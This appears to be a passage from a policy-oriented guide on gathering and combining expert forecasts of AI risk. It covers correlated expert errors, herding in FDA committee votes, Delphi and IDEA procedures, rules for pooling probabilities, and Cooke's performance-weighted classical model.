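The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how far experts' errors overlap. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. Suppose that *n* experts are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation ρ, and that σ² is the variance of one expert's error. The variance of the error in the panel's average is then σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. For *m* fully independent experts it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting these equal gives the effective number of experts:

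*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They warned that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. The table applies the formula to a typical Delphi panel of 25, the 59 people in the Summit survey and the 272 in the MIT study.

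| Correlation of errors | 25 experts | 59 experts | 272 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 59 | 272 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, expanding a panel from 59 experts to 272 increases its effective size by about a tenth of an independent expert. The effective size never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however large the panel.

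Nobody knows ρ, the correlation between experts' errors, for forecasts about AI risk. To measure it, an analyst would need to compare those errors across many questions with known answers. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, since experts who are all correct also agree. The value of 0.3 is therefore only an illustration, but even 0.1 would make the MIT panel equivalent to fewer than ten independent experts.

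Overlapping errors also make published margins of error too narrow. The MIT study's 95% interval for the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities ran from 16.9% to 26.4%, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the average's error) of about 2.4 percentage points. That figure is based on the spread of the panel's answers, which an error shared by everyone doesn't affect. Since 120 experts rated this risk, their answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 26 points. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, that spread would reflect only 70% of the variance of each expert's error, and the error's full standard deviation would be 26 ÷ √0.7, or about 31 points. By the formula, 120 such experts count as 3.3 independent ones, so the standard error of their average would be 31 ÷ √3.3, or about 17 points.

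Recruiting different kinds of expert helps far more than recruiting more of the same kind. If the errors of experts from the same school of thought have a correlation of 0.3, sixty experts from one school count as 3.2 independent experts. Thirty from each of two schools would count as 6.2 if errors were uncorrelated between the schools, and as 4.7 if that correlation were 0.1.

Experts who have never met can make some of the same errors because they learned from the same teachers, data and papers. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. The memos that some attendees read before answering the 2026 Summit survey could have had a similar effect, even if those attendees answered alone. Influence during a meeting is easier to prevent, because organisers can collect everyone's answers before anyone speaks.

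### How voting in turn can go wrong

A panel can lose information even when every member behaves sensibly. For example, a committee might vote aloud, one by one, on whether a new AI model is safe to release. Before anyone studies the model, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each member then studies it alone and has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion, independently of the others.

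Suppose the first two members say yes. The third privately thinks the answer is no, but also says yes because two people's conclusions outweigh one. The fourth realises that the third would have said yes in any case, and so learns nothing from that vote. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so the fourth says yes too, as does everyone afterwards, in what economists call an information cascade.

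If the first two members disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. This assumes that people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own judgement. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The committee therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%.

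If 11 such members voted in secret, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. With 25 members, this would fall below 2%. The committee voting in turn would still be wrong about 15.5% of the time, because only the first few votes reflect members' own study of the model.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence after a cascade. If these independent members voted 11–0 by secret ballot, the odds that they were right would be about 11,000 to 1. If they voted 11–0 in turn, only the first two votes would count as evidence, and the odds would be about 5.4 to 1.

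Unlike in this example, members of real committees explain their votes, so their colleagues can judge the reasons and object. Members also arrive with some of the same errors, so even the secret ballot would be less reliable than these figures suggest.

### What changed when drug advisers voted in secret

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until the summer of 2007, members announced their votes and reasons one after another. Since then they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and have revealed and explained their votes only after the count. Researchers can therefore compare the two procedures on real decisions with serious consequences.

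*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) examined 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. Some members disliked going first. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the doctor the chair asked to vote first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

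The later drugs may have divided opinion more, so the fall in unanimity doesn't prove that members had been herding. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own judgement and others also consider earlier votes. They used the simultaneous votes to measure how often members agree without seeing each other's choices, and the exact order of the older votes to help work out how much more members agreed when they could see them. They estimated that about half of members were willing to follow earlier votes, and that about 9% of votes cast in turn went against the member's own assessment.

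With about 13 voters per question, 9% is roughly one vote. That can turn 12–1 into 13–0, so a little herding can produce a lot of unanimity. That much herding would change the outcome only when the vote was close, but it would more often mislead an official who treats a unanimous panel as much stronger evidence than a divided one.

Two other results suggest that AI panels could be more vulnerable to herding than the FDA's. Newham and Midjord estimated that 55% of temporary committee members were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members, and most people at a one-off meeting on AI risk are like temporary members. In the researchers' simulations, voting in turn fell furthest behind simultaneous voting when members had poor information. AI panels are likely to have poorer information than FDA advisers, who have clinical trials to study.

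#### Better voting or better discussion?

Markou and Chan, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, think that herding during the vote is only part of the explanation. They studied transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found a similar fall in unanimity, from about 45% to 26%. They argue that members have more reason to find out what their colleagues know during the discussion when they won't hear the others' votes before casting their own.

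The transcripts fit this account. After the change, the share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. Discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, measured by how widely the meanings of the words varied. This wider range accounted for about 52% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it may not have been zero, and herding could still explain much of it.

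The explanation matters less to an organiser than to a researcher. Telling members before the discussion that they will vote in secret should reduce herding during the vote and encourage them to ask more questions.

Markou and Chan also found that 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that committees had recommended under the old procedure and the FDA had approved later left the market because of safety or efficacy problems, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new procedure. Among drugs that initially lacked the FDA's most serious warning label, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change and 67% before it, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

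The evidence is weaker than Chan's claim in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* that decisions made by simultaneous voting are "more than twice as effective". Only 11 drugs left the market, and newer drugs had had less time for problems to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new warnings was statistically significant. They estimated an increase in drugs whose existing warnings later had to be strengthened, but that estimate was very imprecise. Because every committee changed its procedure at the same time, other changes around 2007 may also have contributed to the results, although the researchers checked for several of them.

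Secret voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined the non-unanimous votes of one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005. It found that members whose seats meant they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. If later members had simply copied earlier ones, they should have been in the minority less often. Perhaps the first speakers persuaded enough colleagues to form a majority, and later speakers dissented from it.

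Organisers can protect the vote from herding without giving up discussion, which can improve decisions. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts and a model of how FDA committees learn, and concluded that deliberation made the committees' decisions significantly more accurate.

### When experts see each other's scores

Panellists in a Delphi study see how others answered but don't hear each other speak. Reviewers of research proposals are often in the same position, and several experiments have tested how they react.

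For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty to score 47 research proposals. After giving their own scores, most reviewers saw scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other anonymous reviewers. Reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* reports that a control group, which could revise its scores without seeing anyone else's, made no changes.

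The reviewers may have been acting rationally, since a colleague's low score could mean that the colleague had spotted a flaw. But the scores contained no information about the proposals, so any agreement they produced was not evidence of the proposals' quality. This is a serious concern for Delphi studies that show panellists only numbers, because a panel can converge after such feedback even if nobody has learned anything.

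Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers changed theirs 24% less often than everyone else, even though the process was anonymous. An average taken after feedback therefore gives extra weight to the people who change their scores least. That improves the result if they know more, but being highly cited doesn't guarantee that someone is right about a particular proposal.

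Criticism was more persuasive than praise. Reviewers who had given very good scores lowered them 64% of the time after seeing worse ones, while those who had given very bad scores raised them only 24% of the time after seeing better ones. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same competition and a second one, in which 92 evaluators scored 50 proposals for awards of up to $50,000. The second competition showed the same bias. Evaluators who saw lower scores tended to go back and look for more weaknesses. If AI experts respond this way when rating policies, feedback would favour proposals with few obvious faults over ambitious ones that divide opinion. The experiments don't show whether feedback would raise or lower ratings of a danger, where a higher score is unfavourable.

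#### A test of who speaks first

A much larger experiment found no advantage for the person who opens a discussion. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) used 1,544 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, mainly borderline ones on which reviewers disagreed. All reviewers had already filed independent reviews. For a random half of the papers, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and the most negative one to join later. For the other half, they reversed the order.

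The requests worked, as the reviewers who opened the discussion had given initial scores averaging 4.03 out of 6 in the group with positive openers and 2.76 in the group with negative ones. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the positive group and 25% in the negative group. Herding would have produced a higher acceptance rate in the positive group, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

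The spread of reviewers' scores for each paper still fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. Reviewers seem to have converged on the middle of their original opinions, regardless of who spoke first.

Writing down their opinions first may have protected these reviewers from herding, but every group did this, so the experiment can't show what would have happened otherwise. Earlier laboratory studies found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than members' initial opinions did. But in some of those studies people chose when to speak, so the first speakers may have been confident people who might have persuaded the group even if they had spoken last.

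### When influence helps a crowd

Experiments on simpler questions have produced apparently contradictory results. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues had students estimate facts about geography and crime over several rounds. When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but their collective answer did not become more accurate. In 2017 Becker and colleagues found that a group's average estimate did become more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When all the others could see one person's estimate, the average moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

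Becker's groups improved partly because people with poor estimates tended to revise them more. This is the best argument for Delphi, since feedback brings the panel closer to the truth if the people who know least revise their estimates most. The argument fails if people hold firm because they are stubborn or senior.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why the results differed. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Giving one person extra influence usually makes the average worse when the estimates are spread fairly evenly on both sides of the middle, but often makes it better when most are low and a few are extremely high.

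The five estimates from the first section, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, show why. Their mean is 15.6%. Suppose the best possible estimate is 5%, and one expert, picked at random, dominates the discussion, so that the group's answer becomes one-third that expert's estimate and two-thirds the mean. In four cases out of five, the dominant expert is one of the lower four, and the answer falls to between 10.7% and 13.7%, which is closer to 5%. In the fifth case, the expert who said 60% dominates, and the answer rises to 30.4%, which is much further from 5%.

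The benefit comes from diluting an extreme answer. Using the median (5% in this example) does the same without the risk of letting one person dominate a panel, so officials shouldn't take this as an argument for doing that. The reanalysis also covered only questions with a known, positive number as the answer, such as a count or a price. Estimates of AI risk are often lopsided in a similar way, but nobody can check whether the extreme answers are the mistaken ones.

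### The Delphi procedure

Delphi studies try to let experts learn from each other without a dominant speaker. Versions differ, but a standard one has six steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions. Sometimes they use an opening round to ask panellists which issues the questions should cover.
2. Each panellist answers privately, preferably with reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, usually with the median and the range that contains the middle half, and remove names from the comments.
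4. Panellists read the summary and either revise their answers or keep them. Organisers often ask people outside the middle half to explain why.
5. The organisers repeat the feedback and revision until they reach a stopping point.
6. They report the group's answer from the last round, and ideally the remaining disagreement.

#### Feedback in numbers and in reasons

The third step strongly affects what the final agreement means. A median shows panellists only where others stand, while a comment can give them a fact or an argument they had missed. A panellist who reads that a safety test left out a common type of attack has a good reason to change an estimate, but one who learns only that the median is 5% may change it just to be closer to the median.

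The amount of numerical detail may matter less. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the other estimates or only their average. Sharing reasons seems to affect people differently from sharing numbers. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less than those who received statistics, but their changes were more often improvements.

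The MIT study gave its panellists both charts and comments, so nobody can tell from the final answers which had more effect. Organisers of a future study could show half the panel the charts first and the other half the comments first, and record everyone's answers before showing them the other material.

#### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, such as the MIT study's three. Other rules end the poll when answers no longer change much, or when a chosen share of the panel agrees. Stopping at agreement is the riskiest choice, because the organisers keep applying pressure until they get the result they want. They might also stop in a round where agreement is briefly high by chance. If they wait for stable answers, they can find that the panel has settled into two camps, which may be what an official needs to know.

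Thresholds for consensus are also less objective than they look. Ojanen and colleagues called consensus high when 80% of respondents chose either of two neighbouring points on a five-point scale, medium at 70% and low at 60%. They asked their European panel whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models over safety concerns within a few years. Because 41% thought this unlikely and 41% were neutral, the result counted as high consensus on "neutral to unlikely". A reader who saw only that label might think four-fifths of the panel considered such restrictions unlikely.

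Small panels make such labels fragile too. With 22 respondents, each person accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Ojanen's team also reported high consensus, at 81%, that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. If one person had chosen a neutral answer instead, the label would have been medium consensus.

### Does convergence mean accuracy?

Delphi panels nearly always end with less disagreement than they started with. Suppose the five experts above see only that their median is 5%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their answers become 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 32.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers halves, although nobody has received any evidence about the risk itself.

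The median is still 5%, but the mean has dropped from 15.6% to 10.3%. A study that reports means, as the MIT study does, could therefore show a falling risk just because a few people with high estimates moved towards everyone else. If the best possible estimate were 30%, the panel would agree more than before, but its mean would be further from that estimate.

Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how to test for herding. Timothy Hofer and colleagues had reviewers of medical care discuss cases in pairs. Discussion made the members of each pair agree more with each other, but did not bring them closer to reviewers in other pairs, as it should have if it were leading people to the right answer. Organisers of a Delphi study could run a similar test by randomly dividing the panel into two groups that never see each other's answers. If the groups settle on different numbers,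 the agreement within each is poor evidence of accuracy, but even if they settle on the same number, they may share an error from their common training.

Sackman suspected in his 1974 RAND critique of Delphi that much of the method's consensus came from pressure to conform. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of using judgement, or that panels converged because information had spread among their members. He thought panellists mostly conformed to the group statistics they were shown.

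Rowe and Wright were more favourable to Delphi in their 1999 review of studies that compared it with alternatives. Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of people's independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in 2, with 2 ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1, also with 2 ties.

These scores are encouraging, but a win could be by a tiny margin, and many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions. Accuracy is easy to check on such questions, but they don't test the specialist knowledge that is supposed to be Delphi's advantage. The two reviews also conflict less than they seem to, because a panel's answer can improve a little between rounds while its disagreement shrinks a lot, leaving its members somewhat more accurate and far too confident. An official could reasonably prefer a well-run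 Delphi study to an open discussion without accepting that its final consensus proves anything.

Japan has the longest record of national Delphi forecasts. Its government has run large surveys about future science and technology since 1971 and has checked how many of the predicted developments happened. About two decades after the first survey, reviewers judged that roughly two-thirds of the developments in it had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third in full.

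That is a respectable result for forecasts made so far ahead, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. The organisers chose the topics, and a list of safe predictions would score higher than a list of bold ones. Reviewers also had to decide what counted as partly realised. Most importantly, the figures don't compare the panel's first answers with its last, so they can't show whether the extra rounds helped. The surveys provide better evidence that specialists can recognise promising technologies than they do that Delphi feedback improves forecasts.

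### Using a Delphi study to find disagreement

A Policy Delphi avoids much of this problem because its organisers don't need the panel to agree. They use the rounds to find out which options panellists support, what they object to, and whether they disagree about facts or goals.

In their European study, Ojanen and colleagues asked panellists how likely various developments were and, separately, how desirable. Most panellists (86%) thought it desirable to have robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. A single question about priorities would have hidden that gap. There was a similar gap for citizens' participation in European AI policy.

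Panellists gave similar ratings for the overall risk from AI, but their written comments showed that some were thinking about near-term harm to society and others about threats to humanity's survival. Two people who both rate the risk 4 out of 5 for such different reasons would not necessarily support the same policy.

Comments can also conflict with rankings. Several panellists stressed the importance of citizen participation, yet it came last when the panel had to rank governance priorities. The researchers suggest that doubts about feasibility may explain this. Some respondents had complained that they found many options equally important, so the team dropped ranking questions from the second round.

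The researchers never asked panellists to revise earlier answers, so pressure to conform between rounds can't explain much of the agreement they found. For the same reason, the study can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind after reading a good objection. Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first, which further weakens any comparison between the two rounds.

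An official should choose between the two designs based on the decision at hand. If the decision depends on a quantity, such as the chance that AI systems will be able to run a cyberattack on their own by a certain date, a standard Delphi study is a sensible choice. If the decision is whether to pursue licensing, liability or public investment, a Policy Delphi is more useful, because knowing why experts disagree helps more than an average of incompatible goals.

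### What to ask the organisers for

The most valuable record is of each person's answers before they see or hear anyone else's view. In a Delphi study these are the first-round answers, and in a meeting they can be collected by a private vote before the discussion, which takes a few minutes on people's phones. Without them, nobody can tell afterwards how much of the agreement was there from the start.

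An official who has the results from each round can check how the answers shifted. If the median hardly moved and the spread shrank, the first-round spread is the better guide to how uncertain the experts are. If the median moved, the official should ask which argument changed the experts' answers and have someone outside the panel check it. A shift after a new test result is published deserves more trust than a shift after the experts see a chart of other people's answers.

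The comparison should include only people who answered in both rounds, because dropouts can make it look as if opinions changed. Suppose 14 panellists put a risk at 10% and six put it at 40%, for an average of 19%. If three of the six leave, the average falls to about 15% and the panel looks more united, even though nobody changed their mind. In the MIT study, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds.

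For a live vote, the official should ask who voted in what order and what they could see. Polling software that displays a running total makes a secret ballot almost like voting in turn, because people who wait can see which side is ahead. The organisers should hide the total until voting closes. If a committee did vote aloud, the first few votes are the most informative, and a long run of identical votes after them adds little. It also helps to know who opened the discussion, even if the ballot was secret.

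Finally, the official needs a list of what participants read and which talks they heard before answering. A balanced briefing can improve their answers, but its omissions can also skew everyone's answers in the same way. Organisers can measure the briefing's effect by having a random half of the participants answer before reading it and the other half afterwards. If the two halves disagree, the official should read the briefing and decide whether its evidence justifies the difference.

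## Weighting and combining experts' answers

Poll organisers usually combine experts' answers into one number, and their choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down a national power grid within ten years at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Depending on the rule, a newspaper could correctly report their combined estimate as 17.2%, 5% or 4.4%.

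### Three rules, three headlines

The 17.2% is the mean and the 5% is the median. The 4.4% comes from pooling the experts' odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. To pool the odds, an analyst takes their geometric mean by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root, which gives 0.0457. Dividing this by 1 + 0.0457 converts it back into a probability of 4.4%.

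The rules also react differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer is 0.001%, not 0.1% | Highest answer is 90%, not 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Pooled odds | 4.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

The mean makes sense if any of the five could be right and nobody can tell which. It also suits spending decisions. If a $1 billion safeguard would prevent a $10 billion loss, the expected benefit is $1.72 billion using the mean but only $0.5 billion using the median, so the choice of rule decides whether the safeguard is worth buying. But the expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 percentage points, and the mean is almost the same whether the most sceptical expert said 0.1% or 0.001%.

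Extreme answers have little effect on the median, even when they come from a minority who know something important. If the two most worried experts had both said 99%, the median would still be 5%.

Pooling odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities and gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a test result doubles every expert's odds. The pooled odds then double too, and the combined estimate is 8.4% whether the experts update before the analyst pools their answers or the analyst updates the pooled answer afterwards. With the mean, the estimate is 24.0% if the experts update first and 29.4% if the analyst updates afterwards. However, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other experts answer.

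The mean is probably the best default for a risk where a missed warning would do far more harm than a false alarm, as long as someone has asked the most worried expert for reasons. Organisers should still publish the individual answers. Five experts who all said 17.2% would produce the same mean as these five, but they would leave an official in a very different position. An official who sees the original answers can ask why one expert says 0.1% and another says 60%, and finding out could be more useful than any safeguard.

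#### Combining ranges

Experts who estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks next year, often give a range as well as a best guess. It is better to combine these ranges by averaging the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value than by averaging the ends of the ranges, which is a common mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that the answer lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be, while averaging the probabilities gives a wide range with most of the probability at its two ends.

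*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a food poisoning study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probability distribution was close to 200.

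### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules treat the experts as equally reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed in the 1980s that organisers should test experts and give more weight to those who do well. The procedure, known as the classical model, has six steps:

1. The organisers write the target questions and a set of test questions from the same field, usually about ten. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers do, or soon will.
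2. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance.
3. The organisers compute a calibration score from the test questions. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.
4. They compute an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.
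5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight.
6. They give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Software tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

For the calibration score, let *p*ᵢ be the share of true values that should fall in interval *i*, *s*ᵢ the share that did, and *N* the number of test questions. The mismatch is 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts get this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

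The information score for one question is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ ÷ *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the scale that interval *i* covers. The scale runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest numbers anyone gave. Analysts average the scores over all questions.

For example, suppose Clara, Eva and David answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Clara gives wide ranges, Eva gives narrower ones, and David is very sure of himself. The table shows a typical range for each person, how many true values fell in each of the four intervals, and the resulting scores.

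| Expert | Typical range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 34% |
| Eva | 40 to 60 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 65% |
| David | 48 to 52 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 1% |

Six of the ten true values fell outside David's ranges, when only about one should have. His narrow ranges give him the highest information score, but that score doesn't make up for such poor calibration. Eva gets more weight than Clara because her ranges are much more useful and her calibration is still acceptable.

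If the target question is the chance of a major attack, and Clara says 10%, Eva 20% and David 80%, equal weights give 36.7% and performance weights give 17.1%. A cut-off that excluded David would lower the performance-weighted figure only slightly, to 16.6%.

The weights can depend heavily on a single question. If one of the values above Eva's range had fallen just inside it, her calibration score would have been 0.83 rather than 0.31, and her share of the weight would have risen from 65% to 83%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If several of them depend on the same fact, one false belief can ruin an expert's score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

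### The record of performance weights

Performance weights should do well on the test questions used to set them, so a fairer test is to set them with some of the questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 panels run between 2006 and 2015, on subjects from invasive fish to ice sheets. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions.

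Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each panel's questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. The forecast's score, calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set and check the weights, the ratio was 3.36, which means much of the apparent benefit in that test came from fitting the weights to the answers.

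Cooke and two colleagues extended the comparison to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the panels, typically by a factor of 1.63.

Almost all of the advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the larger study, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both did well, but equal weights were slightly safer. An official who mainly worries about outcomes outside the range may reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weights produce.

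Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the combined forecasts came to the truth. The plain average of the experts' middle estimates had a typical error 1.46 times that of a combined range with equal weights and 1.65 times that of one with performance weights. The performance-weighted range cut the error by 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report, because 1/1.65 is about 0.61. Equal weights alone cut it by 32%, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. An organiser with little time should therefore ask for ranges and combine them properly before worrying about weights.

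#### Clemen's objection

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked whether the method would work on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and used them to predict its answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the test with more panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels in 2008, but no significant difference across 40 in 2009.

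Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and used a coin to show why. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Whichever toss the analyst removes, the weights shift towards the expert who thought its result less likely.

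The reply is convincing about Clemen's test, but some doubts remain. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large validation studies, which judge it mainly by the scores it is designed to improve, though the data are public, so others can check. Results also varied widely between panels. In one, performance weights scored more than seven times as high as equal weights, and in another less than half as high. Colson and Cooke found that the method's success depended most on how good the best expert was, and that the number of experts made no clear difference.

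Another objection is that a good score may be due to luck and so be a poor guide to how the expert will do on the next question. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who could differ only by luck. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Experts therefore do seem to differ in skill, at least within one set of questions. But about three-quarters of the 530 experts did badly, with calibration scores below 0.05.

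### The IDEA protocol

The classical model doesn't require experts to talk to each other, but the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi procedure, adds a discussion. It is named after its four stages. In the version that AI researchers have used, experts *investigate* the question and answer it alone, *discuss* the anonymous or named answers with a facilitator, and *estimate* again in private. The organisers then *aggregate* the final answers mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let experts share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

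For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), these four steps are meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert who has to choose a range and then say "I'm 70% sure" may notice that the range is too narrow.

Research by Anca Hanea and colleagues in 2016 found that answers became more accurate after discussion. That supports letting experts talk between two private estimates, but it doesn't guarantee they will do better on questions about AI, where nobody can yet look up most of the answers.

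### When elicitation helps and when it misleads

Granger Morgan, who studies engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned experts about climate change, nuclear reactors and other subjects for decades. Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, describes elicitation as a valuable addition to other evidence. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on the paper, Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. Elicitation is most useful when a decision can't wait for the research to finish.

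Combining experts' answers misleads when nobody has any skill at predicting the outcome. People can know a great deal about a subject without being able to forecast it, and Morgan thinks this becomes more likely as outcomes depend more on how individuals and societies behave. By this standard, specialists may be able to judge whether an AI model can write working malware, but their estimates of how many criminals will use it are less reliable, and their predictions of how governments will respond are less reliable still.

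Words can also hide disagreement, because the members of a panel could all call a catastrophe "likely" and still have very different probabilities in mind. When Morgan asked senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they attached to certain terms, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 among them.

Overconfidence is harder to fix, but good questioning helps. In Morgan's example, a colleague says a drive to the airport could take at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that led to a missed flight and raises the maximum to 65. Written questionnaires rarely prompt people to recall such cases. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

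Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements instead of combining them. If experts have different theories of how something works, the combined answer may represent nobody's view. Morgan objects most strongly to combining answers before putting them into a non-linear model, where doubling an input doesn't double the output. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Their average, 25.5% a year, implies a 95% chance of at least one accident in ten years. But calculating the ten-year chance separately for each expert gives 10% and 99.9%, which average 55%.

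### From hacking puzzles to cyber risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. AI companies often test models on hacking puzzles, but a test score doesn't measure how much damage criminals could do with the model. SaferAI asked experts to estimate that damage from the scores.

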